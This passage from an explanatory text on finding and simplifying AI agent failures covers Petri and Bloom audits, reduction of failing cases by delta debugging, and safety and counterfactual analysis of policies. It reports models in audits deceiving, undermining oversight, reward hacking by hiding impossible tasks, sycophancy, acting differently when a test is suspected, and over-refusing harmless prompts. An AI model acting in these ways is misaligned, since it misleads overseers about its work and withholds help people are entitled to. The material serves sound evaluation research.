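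Petri returns transcripts, scores and summaries, which help a tester find kinds of failure that nobody had thought to look for. In Petri's first large trial, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 leading models of the time and found cases of deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for the current version, lists more than 170 built-in seed instructions.

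Letting the auditor go back and retry makes Petri better at finding failures but worse at measuring how often they happen. Suppose a target misbehaves in 2% of attempts at some point in a conversation, and the auditor tries 20 times. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If the transcript includes only the attempt in which the target misbehaved, readers can tell that the failure is possible but can't estimate its rate.

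### Measuring one behaviour

Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) takes a single behaviour chosen by the researcher and measures how often and how severely it occurs. Rubinlake's *Bloom Assess* describes its four stages. One model interprets the description of the behaviour and any example transcripts, and another generates scenarios intended to bring the behaviour out. Bloom then runs the scenarios with simulated users and tools, and a judge model scores each transcript.

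The results include an average score for how strongly the behaviour was present, and an elicitation rate, which is the share of runs that showed it. Models with the same average can have very different elicitation rates. Suppose a tester counts any score of 7 or more out of 10 as showing the behaviour. A model that scores 4 in every run has an elicitation rate of zero. A model that scores 7 in half of its runs and 1 in the rest also averages 4, but its rate is 50%.

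Gupta and colleagues report that Bloom's scores correlated strongly with their own hand labels, and that Bloom reliably separated ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. They also published results for four behaviours in 16 models. Bloom measures how often a behaviour occurs in scenarios it generated to provoke that behaviour, so a rate of 10% does not mean that the behaviour will occur in one in ten ordinary conversations.

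### The auditor's context changes the result

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) showed in *Audit tools of the trade* that a score can depend heavily on what the auditor has read. They used Petri to test coding agents for three behaviours, including reward hacking, defined here as using unintended workarounds to complete an impossible coding task. Some auditors received no extra material, while others could browse a real codebase for inspiration or read transcripts of the target's performance on a related benchmark.

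The table shows average reward-hacking scores from 1 to 10, with 20 runs per cell except for one with 18. The auditors were GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, and the targets were DeepSeek V4 Flash and Grok 4.5.

| Auditor and target | No extra material | Codebase | Benchmark transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 auditing DeepSeek | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 auditing Grok | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok auditing DeepSeek | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
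| Grok auditing Grok | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok looked almost faultless when a Grok auditor had the codebase, scoring 1.3, and seriously flawed when the auditor had the transcripts, scoring 9.1. The Grok auditor also gave Grok a higher average than DeepSeek with no extra material, but a lower one with the codebase. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance with so few runs, so a tester should not rank the two models on either result.

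The transcripts were meant to help the auditor learn the target's habits, but they came with the benchmark's abstract. When Slater and colleagues supplied only the abstract, most of the increase remained, so the auditors had apparently learned more about building a tempting situation than about the particular target. The increase disappeared with seed instructions from another study that described reward hacking differently. With those instructions, the codebase still lowered scores in three of the four pairs, but neither effect was significant under that study's own yes-or-no grading.

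Neither resource had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours, sycophancy (supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user) and compliance with harmful instructions. Safety filters blocked calls to the GPT-5.6 auditor in some harmful-compliance audits, but not in those where the auditor had the codebase. Restrictions on an auditor can therefore determine which situations a target faces. Slater and colleagues recommend piloting an audit with several auditor models before relying on its scores.

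### Whether the situation is realistic

The rules of Go limit what an opponent can do and determine who won. In a Petri audit, by contrast, a language model writes the user's messages and the result of every action taken by the target, the model being audited. It may write a file that contradicts an earlier one, or fill a simulated office with documents that all concern the same temptation. If the target responds oddly to an inconsistency, its response may still be rational given what it knew. The target may also behave differently because it suspects a test.

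More realistic material can change an audit's result. In the two pairs with a Grok auditor, the codebase raised the judges' realism ratings for the reward-hacking audits from 6.8 to 8.3 and from 6.3 to 7.5. These were also the pairs in which reward hacking fell sharply. The targets may have behaved better because the work looked real or because the codebase restricted the auditor to less tempting scenarios. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

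Krippendorff's alpha for the realism ratings was at most 0.15, on a scale where 1 means the judges agree perfectly and about 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance. Slater and colleagues attribute this to most ratings lying in a narrow band, which leaves little variation for the judges to agree about. Either way, the ratings are a poor guide to which of two scenarios is more realistic. Comparing the scenarios with records of real use would be a better check.

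### Whether the auditor led the target into it

The cyclic opponent also led KataGo into trouble, but KataGo chose all its own moves and had many chances to escape. An auditor can go further and write the beginning of the target's reply, in which case the auditor produced part of the failure. If the user's messages ask for the bad action, the test measures obedience, which may be what the tester wants, but not whether the target would choose the action unprompted.

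Pressure alone does not excuse a failure, since sycophancy as defined above always involves pressure. A failure is excusable only if the target had no better option. A target given an impossible coding task can report that the task is impossible, so it could have avoided a workaround that hides the problem. In other scenarios, the auditor may have ruled out every acceptable action, just as a search for low reward may wall off the goal of a maze. As with other policies, the tester can look for a better option by giving other models the same situation. If they all fail, a better option may still exist, because the models may share a weakness.

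### Whether the judge is right

The rules of Go determine the winner, which gives an exact oracle, but the result of an audit depends on how the judge reads a transcript. Slater and colleagues averaged the scores of three models from different developers and found moderate agreement, with an alpha between 0.63 and 0.75 for the behaviours. They did not compare the scores with human judgments, so they could have missed mistakes that the three models shared.

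Even small error rates matter when the behaviour is rare. Suppose it occurs in 100 of 10,000 runs, and the judge detects 90% of these but also wrongly flags 3% of the others. It will flag 90 real cases and 297 false ones, so only 23% of the flagged transcripts will show the behaviour. A person can confirm a single striking failure by reading the transcript. To measure how often the behaviour occurs, though, the tester needs to label a random sample by hand, including transcripts that the judge passed, and use it to estimate both kinds of error.

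## Reducing a failure to the smallest case that still fails

Searches often return failures that contain a lot of irrelevant detail. A Go position may take a hundred moves to build, and an auditor model may write dozens of files before the target misbehaves. To reduce such a case, the tester removes parts of it and reruns the agent after each removal to see whether it still fails.

### Why a small case is worth the effort

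A person can understand a maze with two walls at a glance. If removing either wall makes the agent succeed, the failure depends on both. Hildebrandt and Zeller (2000), in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*, point out that a minimal test case also represents all the bug reports that differ from it only in irrelevant details. Thousands of crashes that a fuzzer counts as distinct might therefore reduce to a few cases.

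Small cases also make repairs easier, at least for language models. In *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2025) collected 200 faulty programs from coding contests, each with an input that made it give a wrong answer. The median input was over 1 MB. Reduction programs written by a language model shrank the inputs by 89.1% on average, in one case from 3 MB to three lines. When four language models tried to repair the faulty programs, giving them the reduced input instead of the full one raised their success rate within ten attempts by up to 53.8%. The gain may be smaller for newer models that handle long inputs better.

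### How delta debugging works

In *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002) automated this work with ddmin, a delta debugging algorithm. The tester divides the case into elements that can be present or absent, such as walls, cars, recorded steps or sentences. The agent must fail when all the elements are present and succeed when all are absent. Some failures, such as a contradiction between two purchases, need no reduction. Finding the fewest changed decisions takes a different kind of search.

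Ideally, the result would be globally minimal, meaning that no smaller selection of the original elements makes the agent fail. With n elements there are 2ⁿ possible selections, so proving this by testing alone is usually impractical. The algorithm guarantees only a 1-minimal result, meaning that removing any single element makes the failure disappear.

A 1-minimal failing set may not be the smallest one. Suppose an agent fails in any maze that contains wall 8, and also in any that contains both wall 1 and wall 2. The set {1, 2} is 1-minimal because removing either wall stops the failure, but {8} is smaller. Given walls 1 to 8, ddmin would test the first four walls, see the agent fail, and return {1, 2} without testing wall 8 alone.

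The algorithm starts with n = 2 and repeats these steps:

1. Split the current elements into n parts of roughly equal size and test each part alone. If the agent fails with one of them, keep only that part and start again with n = 2.
2. Otherwise, test what remains after removing each part in turn. If the agent still fails, discard the removed part and start again with n − 1 parts, or two if that is larger.
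3. Otherwise, double n, up to the number of elements, and start again.
4. If each part already contains only one element, stop.

The result is 1-minimal because the algorithm stops only after it has tried removing every remaining element by itself.

### A maze with eight walls

Suppose a maze has eight removable walls, and the agent fails exactly when walls 3 and 6 are both present. The table shows every test ddmin runs if it stores its results to avoid repeating tests.

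| Test | Walls present | Agent | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | succeeds | |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | succeeds | split into four parts |
| 3 | 1, 2 | succeeds | |
| 4 | 3, 4 | succeeds | |
| 5 | 5, 6 | succeeds | |
| 6 | 7, 8 | succeeds | remove one part at a time |
| 7 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | fails | discard 1 and 2 |
| 8 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | succeeds | |
| 9 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | fails | discard 7 and 8, then split into single walls |
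| 10 | 3 | succeeds | |
| 11 | 4 | succeeds | |
| 12 | 5 | succeeds | |
| 13 | 6 | succeeds | remove one wall at a time |
| 14 | 4, 5, 6 | succeeds | |
| 15 | 3, 5, 6 | fails | discard 4 |
| 16 | 3, 6 | fails | discard 5 and stop |

After test 16, the algorithm does not need to test walls 3 and 6 separately, because it already did so in tests 10 and 13. It has run 16 tests, whereas testing every possible subset would take 256. Without stored results, it would have run 34.

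A simpler method does even better on this maze. The tester removes the walls one at a time, and puts a wall back if the agent succeeds without it. This leaves walls 3 and 6 after eight tests. The ddmin algorithm does better when a case has many elements and few of them matter. Zeller and Hildebrandt used it to cut a web page that crashed the Mozilla browser from 896 lines to a single eight-character tag in 57 tests.

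Hildebrandt and Zeller prove that, for an input of n elements, ddmin needs at most 2 × log₂(n) tests if one element causes the failure by itself, and n² + 3n tests in the worst case. For 1,024 elements, these limits are 20 tests and about a million tests.

### When runs are random

The algorithm relies on one run being enough to tell whether a case fails. Suppose the maze agent fails in only 60% of runs when walls 3 and 6 are both present. A single run would then have a 40% chance of showing no failure. With five runs, the chance of seeing no failure falls to 0.4⁵, or about 1%.

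But counting a case as failing if any of the five runs fails creates the opposite error. A case that fails 5% of the time has a 23% chance of failing at least once in five runs. Wrongly accepting such a case does more harm than missing a failure, which may leave an unnecessary element in the result. The accepted case has lost an element that the failure depends on, and ddmin continues reducing from that case. Storing results makes both errors permanent.

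The remedy is to require more than one failure. If the tester runs each case ten times and accepts it only after at least three failures, there is a 1.2% chance of rejecting a case that fails 60% of the time and the same chance of accepting one that fails 5% of the time. The tester can stop early after three failures or eight successes, since either decides the result.

Holding the simulator's random events fixed would make one run enough to test each case, but the reduced case might then fail only under those events. Removing an element can also change the order in which the simulator uses its random numbers, so the reduced case may not get the same events as the original.

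Repeating every test takes a long time when simulations are slow. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) tried to reduce this time for an elevator dispatcher, a wheeled robot steered by a neural network, and a robot arm controlled by GR00T N1.7, a model that turns images and instructions into movements. Their basic method reruns every candidate case and checks statistically whether it produces the same kind of failure. A faster version provisionally removes parts of the case, repeats runs only when necessary, and returns to an earlier case if a later check fails.

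The reduced cases often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. Valle and colleagues attribute this to removing parts of the run that added randomness. As with other searches, the tester should still measure the final case's failure rate on fresh runs.

### When the reduced case is impossible or unsolvable

Removing an element can leave a situation that makes no sense, such as a tool's reply without the call that requested it. Zeller and Hildebrandt therefore allow a third test result, "unresolved", which ddmin treats like a passing test. This keeps impossible cases out of the result but can waste many tests. When Hildebrandt and Zeller reduced a C program that crashed a compiler, they removed individual characters and needed 733 tests to get from 755 characters to 77. Many of the removals produced invalid programs.

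It helps to remove elements in units that make sense by themselves. The tester can remove a tool call together with its reply, or a locked door together with its key. If ddmin could remove only one item of a pair at a time, it might keep both even though neither mattered.

A reduced case can also be valid but unsolvable. Removing a wall never makes a maze unsolvable, but removing a bridge can, and then any agent would fail. The tester should therefore check that some other policy can still succeed. Only candidates on which the agent fails need this check, which in the eight-wall example means four of the 16.

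Reduction keeps every element that a valid case requires, even those unrelated to the failure. *Automata Models for Effective Bug Description* (Yaacov, Amram and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an online shop that crashes when a customer adds a certain product twice and later removes it. Every valid test must open a session and log in, so those steps remain in the reduced case. Yaacov and colleagues instead learn a pattern that matches every failing sequence of actions and no passing one. The pattern can also match impossible sequences, so it can leave out the login.

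### When removing more brings the failure back

A failure is monotone if adding elements to a failing case never makes the agent succeed. For monotone failures, a 1-minimal case contains no smaller failing case. If it did, the tester could add back all but one of the missing elements, and the agent would still fail with only one element missing, which contradicts 1-minimality. *SkillReducer* (2026), which uses ddmin to shorten the descriptions that direct an agent to the right skill, assumes a monotone test.

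Agents do not always behave this way. Suppose an agent gets stuck when there are as many walls on its left as on its right, unless there are none at all. Call two walls on the left L1 and L2, and two on the right R1 and R2. If the walls are listed in the order L1, L2, R1, R2, ddmin tests each half, each single wall and each set of three. The agent succeeds every time, so ddmin returns all four walls, even though L1 and R1 alone would make it fail.

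With the order L1, R1, L2, R2, ddmin finds the smaller case on its first test, so a tester can run it several times with the elements in different orders. The tester can also try removing each pair of elements from the final result. That takes 6 tests for four elements and 190 for twenty, so it is practical only once the case is small.

### When the cause changes

A reduced case may fail for a different reason from the original. In the game levels described earlier, an agent that had learned the wrong goal ran past the coin to the far end. Suppose such a level has a bridge over a pit, and the reduction removes the bridge. If the agent then falls in, it still fails to collect the coin, so a test that checks only for the coin will accept the change. The tester ends up with a case about jumping over pits and learns nothing about the wrong goal.

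To avoid this, the test can specify how the agent has to fail, for example by reaching the far end without the coin. Valle and colleagues similarly group failures into classes and require each reduced case to stay in the original class. The description of the failure should not be too exact, because a test that required the agent to finish in the same position after the same number of steps would reject almost every removal.

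The tester can also check the result against the original case. If walls 3 and 6 explain the failure, removing wall 3 from the full eight-wall maze should make the agent succeed. If the agent still fails, the original failure has another cause that needs its own reduction. In the earlier example where either {1, 2} or {8} was enough, this check would reveal the effect of wall 8.

### The words that trigger a refusal

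Language models sometimes refuse harmless requests because they contain alarming words. In *DDOR*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used delta debugging to find the smallest part of a prompt that still triggers a refusal. They tested six models from 2025, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Their program removes whole sentences first and individual words only when one sentence is left, which keeps most of the shortened prompts readable. A small language model classifies each response as a refusal or not. Its labels matched the majority judgment of three human experts on 394 of 400 responses.

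For a question about how to kill a Python process, the program isolated the word "kill". Finding such a fragment took an average of 10.6 calls to the model for prompts from the XSTest benchmark and 17.7 for prompts from OR-Bench. Prompts averaged about 8 words in XSTest and 18 in OR-Bench, so removing one word at a time would have taken roughly as many calls. Zhou and colleagues test only what remains after removing each part, not the part itself. On the eight-wall maze, this approach would take 12 tests instead of 16.

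They then tested whether the fragments explained the refusals by having another model replace only the fragment with milder wording. For example, the tested model answered the question when "kill" was changed to "terminate". The table shows the share of refused prompts that the models answered after rewriting, averaged over the six models.

| Benchmark | Only the fragment rewritten | Whole prompt rewritten |
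|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 86.4% | 82.8% |
| OR-Bench | 52.0% | 63.9% |

For the longer OR-Bench prompts, changing the fragment often wasn't enough, and rewriting the whole prompt worked better, which suggests that other words also contributed. Zhou and colleagues similarly describe a fragment as sufficient to trigger a refusal, but not necessarily the only cause. Some OR-Bench prompts were also actually harmful, so refusing them may have been correct.

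A model might also reasonably refuse the reduced text, because fragments such as "bomb-making" have lost the context that made the request harmless. The test checked only whether the model refused, not whether it should have answered. Zhou and colleagues therefore used the fragments to build new prompts, which two other models screened for harm. GPT-5 refused 73.1% of the 962 new prompts built from OR-Bench fragments, compared with 66.2% of the original benchmark.

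### The edits a coding agent did not need

The same approach can identify which of an agent's actions mattered. A coding agent often tries several repairs before one works, and leaves parts of the failed attempts in the code. In one repair of a Linux memory leak, the agent changed 21 lines although only three were necessary. *TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) removes such leftovers by reducing the agent's trace. It keeps a removal only if the repair still works, which is the reverse of the usual test.

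TRIM first groups the edits the agent made between one test run and the next, since these usually belong to the same attempt. It tries removing each group, starting with the latest. It then does the same for all edits to each file, and finally for individual edits. TRIM reapplies the remaining edits and repeats the tests without rerunning the agent, so it shows which edits the result needed, but not what the agent would have done without the removed ones.

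Across four coding agents working on Linux bugs, TRIM removed 17.9% to 32.9% of the changed lines. For the agent with the largest reduction, Mathai and colleagues compared this with ddmin applied directly to the blocks of changed code:

| | TRIM | ddmin |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lines removed | 32.9% | 31.5% |
| Total test runs | about 2,600 | about 5,200 |
| Most test runs for one bug | 16 | 43 |

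The difference in lines removed was not statistically significant, but each test run took about 30 minutes, so halving the number of runs matters. TRIM used the order of events in the trace to infer which edits belonged together, while ddmin had to discover this by testing. A tester reducing a failing trace can group its steps in the same way.

TRIM can repeat its search until the set of edits is 1-minimal, or stop after one pass. Both versions produced identical repairs for 96.4% of the traces, so removing some edits rarely made others removable. Asking a language model to shorten the repairs worked less well. The model removed at most 13.4% of the changed lines for any of the four agents, and between 3.8% and 44.9% of its attempts were invalid, for example because they brought the bug back.

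A reduction can also remove something that the tests do not check. On a separate set of general programming problems, 3 of 330 shortened repairs failed tests that were hidden from TRIM. Reducing a failure carries an equivalent risk, because the test may accept a smaller case that lacks the behaviour that made the original interesting.

### How much of a prompt a model needs

Many prompts contain few-shot examples, which are worked examples of the task. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) used ddmin to find how much of these examples six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters needed. The models had to turn requests for Python programs into logical expressions. The examples were 1,749 characters long. A shorter version was good enough if the model gave the same answers as before to two requests and did so again when rerun. If the second run differed, the result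 was unresolved.

On average, ddmin removed 65.3% of the characters (range 38.4% to 87.3%). The models relied most on labels and logical structure, and much of the ordinary prose was unnecessary. These figures come from a single prompt and models that are now old, so they are weak evidence of how much another prompt could shrink.

The second run did not catch every unreliable result. When Alfageeh and colleagues ran each reduced prompt ten more times, only four of the six models matched their original answers every time at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. At 0.5, only three did. Two runs can miss an unreliable prompt because one that works 80% of the time still has a 64% chance of passing both.

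The reduced prompts were also partly specific to the model. Alfageeh and colleagues tested each one on the five other models at temperature 0, for 30 combinations. Only 22 produced usable output, and eight matched the original answers exactly. One model's reduced prompt worked on none of the others, and the shortest prompts generally transferred worst. After retraining an agent or switching to another one, a tester should therefore rerun the original case as well as the reduced one.

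### Removing elements or finding the smallest change

Another way to simplify a failure is to look for the smallest change that turns a success into a failure. Zeller and Hildebrandt's more general algorithm, dd, shrinks a failing case while adding elements to a successful one, until the two are as similar as possible. On the line that crashed Mozilla, dd took 7 tests to find a single character that made the difference, while ddmin took 26 tests to reduce the same line.

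In the eight-wall maze, the agent succeeds with walls 1 to 4, fails with walls 1 to 6, and succeeds with walls 1 to 5. Only three tests are needed to show that adding wall 6 to the first five causes the failure. They do not show that wall 3 is also necessary, because it is present in all of them. The ddmin result includes both wall 3 and wall 6, and a reader can understand it without comparing it to a successful case.

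Small changes are more useful than removal for quantities that cannot be removed, such as a speed or a distance. For example, the earlier truck that accelerates whenever at least 5 positions remain stops safely on a line that ends at 10 but crashes on one that ends at 11. In both runs it reaches position 6 at speed 3, with 4 positions left on the shorter line and 5 on the longer one. Comparing the two runs reveals the faulty threshold, which removing packages would not.

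The smallest change that causes a failure can also make the task impossible, in which case the failure isn't evidence of a flaw in the policy. At position 6 on the shorter line, a truck moving at speed 3 can still stop, but at speed 4 it can't stop before position 12, so every policy would crash. As with removals, the tester has to check that the failing case is still solvable.

Removing elements works better when a case has many parts and the tester does not know which ones matter. Looking for the smallest change works better when a very similar successful case exists, or when the task needs every element. The two methods also work well together, since a tester can first remove the irrelevant elements and then vary the remaining distances and speeds to find where the failure begins.

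## Finding the faulty decision when the simulator can be searched

A reduced failing case often contains several decisions, and the tester needs to know which one made the failure unavoidable. A program can identify that decision exactly if it can start the simulator from any state and list every possible result of each action.

### Walking back from the failure

Jain and colleagues do this for tasks with written rules where an action can have more than one outcome, such as braking that sometimes fails. Their program first looks for a failing run. The policy chooses the actions and the program chooses their outcomes, favouring those that bring the run closer to failure. For the truck, closeness is roughly the distance left to the end of the line. If several outcomes are equally close to failure, the program can look further ahead. In tasks with random outcomes, this search generally found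 many more failing runs than picking outcomes at random, except in a block-stacking task, where no version found any.

The program then goes backwards through the failing run and decides whether each state is safe, meaning that some policy can avoid failure from there whatever happens. A safe state has the value 0 and an unsafe one has the value 1. Every failed state has the value 1, and for any other state s,

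V(s) = min over actions a of [max over possible next states s′ of V(s′)]

The minimum is over actions because the policy can choose the best one, and the maximum is over outcomes because a safe action must work even with the worst outcome. A fault is then a decision that can take the agent from a state with value 0 to one with value 1.

For the truck, the program finds that (10, 4) is unsafe and (6, 3) is safe, so the fault is the acceleration at (6, 3). The program stores these answers. When it reaches (3, 2), it needs no new search, because accelerating there leads to (6, 3), which is stored as safe. The same applies to (1, 1) and (0, 0).

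If every action has only one outcome, an unsafe state can never lead back to a safe one, so a failing run that starts in a safe state contains exactly one fault. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) proves a similar result for web agents with a limited number of steps per task. In such cases, the tester can also find the fault by repeatedly halving the run, which takes about ten safety checks for 1,000 steps.

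When outcomes are random, an agent can make a faulty decision and then become safe again by luck. Suppose a car drives across a frozen lake where the ice might break, then drives onto a second frozen lake and falls through. Both decisions to drive onto the ice are faults, although the first did no harm. The program therefore has to check the whole run. It also ignores probabilities, so it treats a one-in-a-million risk the same as an even chance.

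### How the search decides whether a state is safe

Jain and colleagues call their main search TarjanSafe. To check a state, it takes these steps:

1. If the state is a failure or the search has already marked it unsafe, the answer is "unsafe". If it is a goal or the search has already marked it safe, the answer is "safe".
2. Otherwise, try an action and check each of its possible outcomes in the same way.
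3. If an outcome leads back to a state that the search is still checking, treat it as safe for now, because going round in circles without failing also avoids failure.
4. If every outcome passes, accept the action and stop. If any outcome is unsafe, try the next action.
5. If no actions remain, mark the state unsafe.

The answer in step 3 is provisional because the search may still find a failure elsewhere in the loop. TarjanSafe therefore marks states as safe only after checking the whole loop. To tell when the check is complete, it uses Tarjan's 1972 algorithm, which finds groups of states that can all reach one another.

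This is usually fast, because a safe state often has a simple loop nearby, such as staying parked, and an unsafe state often has a failure only a few steps away. But *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) proves that the running time can grow exponentially. Its example has layers of two states each, and every action can lead to either state in the next layer. The only way back to the start is from the end, so TarjanSafe can't mark any state safe until it has followed every path. With 20 layers, the example has 42 states and more than a million paths.

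Their replacement, iPI, starts with a guess at a safe policy and changes a decision only when it finds that the decision leads to an unsafe state. Each unsuccessful round identifies at least one more unsafe state, so there cannot be more rounds than states. On the original benchmarks, iPI and TarjanSafe took about the same time. In a game modelled on Flappy Bird, where the bird returns to the start after each crossing, iPI was exponentially faster at confirming safe states.

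Schmalz and Jain also considered working backwards from every possible failure. This method has the best worst-case running time of the three, but it ran out of memory on these tasks because there were too many failed states to list.

### How many decisions would have to change

The tester may also want to know how far the policy is from being safe. Jain and colleagues call a state r-safe if some policy avoids failure from there while choosing a different action from the tested policy at most r times in any run. The search starts each run with r allowed changes and subtracts one each time it departs from the tested policy.

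Suppose the truck's policy accelerated in every state. A safe policy starting from (6, 3) would need three changes, braking at (6, 3), (8, 2) and (9, 1) to stop at 9. A search limited to one or two changes would find no safe policy, so it would miss the bug.

For some bugs, no finite number of changes is enough. For example, a robot might patrol a corridor forever and turn towards the stairs every time it passes them. A safe policy has to overrule it once per lap, even though the robot always makes the same mistake. Counting the states in which the two policies differ would avoid this problem, but Jain and colleagues found that this took far too much computation.

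TarjanSafe was tested on small neural-network policies for block-stacking and sliding-puzzle tasks, control problems such as balancing a pole, and trucks that had to avoid driving past the end of a line. For most tasks, the policy chosen was the best-performing one that was still unsafe. With no limit on changes, TarjanSafe found at least one fault in 86% of the failing runs, and in nearly all of those it found exactly one. A run may have no fault because the agent was unsafe from the start, so finding none does not necessarily mean that the search failed.

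Limiting the search to one or two changes made it miss many bugs and did not speed up confirming them. The unlimited search often found a safe loop almost immediately, but a limited search cannot use a loop that requires a change on every lap.

The limits did help in some of the slowest cases, where the program had to prove that a state was unsafe. Ruling out every policy within one change takes much less work than ruling out every policy. The limited searches also more often reported several faults in a single run, but these faults are weaker evidence because a policy with more changes might still have avoided the failure.

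A tester who knows the fault can use it to guide a repair. Cascioli, Jain and colleagues extend the method toward repair in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*.

### Avoiding the crash without finding the fault

A user may ask what the agent could have done differently, and the answer does not have to involve the fault. The table shows what happens when one of the truck's decisions changes and its other actions stay the same. The truck brakes at every step after the fourth.

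| Where the change comes | New action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | wait | stops at 9, in the goal |
| (1, 1) | hold speed | stops at 10, in the goal |
| (1, 1) | brake | stops at 5, short of the goal |
| (3, 2) | hold speed | crashes |
| (3, 2) | brake | stops at 7, short of the goal |
| (6, 3) | hold speed | crashes |
| (6, 3) | brake | stops at 9, in the goal |

Five of the seven changes avoid the crash, but only one of them corrects the fault. Braking at the second or third decision prevents the crash but leaves the truck short of the goal. A search for the smallest change in acceleration would return either waiting at (0, 0) or holding the speed at (1, 1), because both are smaller changes than switching from accelerating to braking. It would therefore identify a decision that was not faulty.

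The answer can depend on what the agent did after the crash became unavoidable. Suppose the truck had also accelerated at (10, 4). Braking at (6, 3) alone would no longer prevent the crash, because the next recorded action would speed the truck up again. The only single change that prevents the crash would then be braking at (1, 1), although the fault is still at (6, 3).

### Showing users a sequence that works

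*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) describes a program that shows users how different actions could have avoided a failure. The program goes back a fixed number of steps from the failure and searches for alternative action sequences from there. Each sequence must avoid the failure under the same random events as the original run. The search also tries to minimise how much the actions differ from the original ones, how many of them differ, how early the changes come, and the risk of failure under other random events. Because these aims can conflict, the program returns several sequences with different trade-offs.

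The search program was tested on a driving agent that had crashed in 247 of 1,000 highway runs and a tomato-growing agent whose plant had died in 62 of 2,000 runs. It looked back five steps from each crash and ten from each plant death, and found action sequences that would have avoided 89% of the crashes and all of the plant deaths. The best alternative method for the driving agent changed one action at a moment when the agent was uncertain, and would have avoided 53% of the crashes.

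On average, the highway sequences avoided a crash in 85% of simulations in which other cars behaved differently. In the farming task, every method scored zero on this measure, so the sequences apparently depended on the original weather. A sequence that works only when the original random events are replayed does not show that the agent chose badly.

Gajcin and Dusparic also tested whether the sequences helped people understand crashes. They showed 30 people complete sequences, which gave the past action to change and what to do instead. Another 30 saw only which action to change. Both groups then studied new crashes without explanations. They identified the right action about equally often (42.6% and 42.2%) and suggested a correction that worked in 17.0% and 18.5% of cases. The first group was still significantly more confident that they understood the agent. The participants were not experts,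 so the sequences may be more useful to developers.

These searches can require many simulator runs. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses a third of a budget of 400 runs to find conditions that the failure depends on, then concentrates on changing those conditions. It evaluates methods by how often they find a change that avoids the failure and how small that change is.

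### Small changes to doses and engine power

Some actions are quantities, such as an insulin dose, so counting changed actions says little about how large the changes are. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, instead minimise the total relative change,

D = Σ |aₜ − a′ₜ| / (|aₜ| + δ)

where aₜ is the original action at step t, a′ₜ is the new one, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Raising a dose from 0.10 to 0.12 units adds about 0.2 to D, while raising one from 0.01 to 0.03 adds about 2, although both changes are 0.02 units. The measure therefore strongly discourages giving insulin at a time when the original plan gave almost none.

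The new run must earn a higher total reward than the original. The user can also require it to follow a fixed rule in certain states, such as giving 0.03 units whenever blood glucose is below 100 mg/dL. To find such runs, Dong and colleagues train a new policy that earns the usual reward minus a penalty proportional to D. The penalty only encourages small changes, so they generate ten runs from each starting point and check which ones improve on the original.

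The method was tested on simulated diabetes patients and a lunar lander. In the main lander experiment, at least one of the ten runs improved on the original in 81% of cases. When a fixed rule applied in certain states, this fell to 65% with one version of the rule and 31% with the other. Running the original policy again produced an improvement in 61% of cases, so a higher reward is weak evidence that the original decisions were bad. Any improvement counted, however small. The tests did not examine whether the results helped doctors or engineers.

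### States that could never have occurred

Another kind of explanation changes the situation instead of the agent's past actions. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) looks for the smallest change to an Atari game image that makes the agent choose a different action. The change is measured in a compressed version of the agent's internal representation, and a neural network then generates the new image. The method shows what the agent responds to, but not whether the other action would be better.

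To test this, they trained one agent to play Space Invaders normally and another that could not see its own ship. The two earned similar scores. After watching videos, 57% of 30 participants correctly identified the flawed agent. After seeing the generated images, 90% did, and 60% could say what was wrong with it. In the images made for the flawed agent, the ship never moved. A second group instead saw the most similar real game images in which the agent had acted differently. Their success rate fell from 63% to 47%, although that drop was not statistically significant. The real images often differed from the original in too many ways to show which differences mattered.

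Some of the generated images showed impossible game states. Participants rated their realism 4.00 out of 6 on average, compared with 4.97 for real images. In another game, Seaquest, one image showed two of the player's submarines, which never happens. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes such errors to gaps in the compressed representation, where points do not correspond to realistic states.

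A state can also look normal but be unreachable. At (10, 4) the truck is certain to crash, while at position 4 with the same speed it could brake and stop exactly at 10. But a truck that starts from rest needs at least 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 positions to reach speed 4, so it could never have been going that fast at position 4. Gajcin and Dusparic give a similar example in which a car would have avoided a crash by being in the left lane, but another vehicle was blocking that lane.

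Similarity alone is a poor guide to how easily an agent can get from one state to another. Two cars on opposite sides of a motorway barrier may be only a few metres apart, but one might have to drive several kilometres to reach the other's position. *RACCER* (2023) therefore measures how many actions it takes to reach the new state, and how likely the agent is to choose them.

### When there is no accurate simulator

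A hospital cannot replay a patient's illness with a different treatment. It may have records it can use to estimate how often each treatment works, but even perfect estimates do not determine what would have happened to a particular patient given another treatment.

Suppose treatment A cures 60% of patients and treatment B cures 70%. A patient received A and was not cured. Out of every 100 patients, A fails for 40. If B would cure everyone whom A cures, it would cure only 10 of those 40, or 25%. But B might instead cure all 40. The chance that B would have cured this patient is therefore anywhere from 25% to 100%, and we cannot narrow that range from the cure rates alone.

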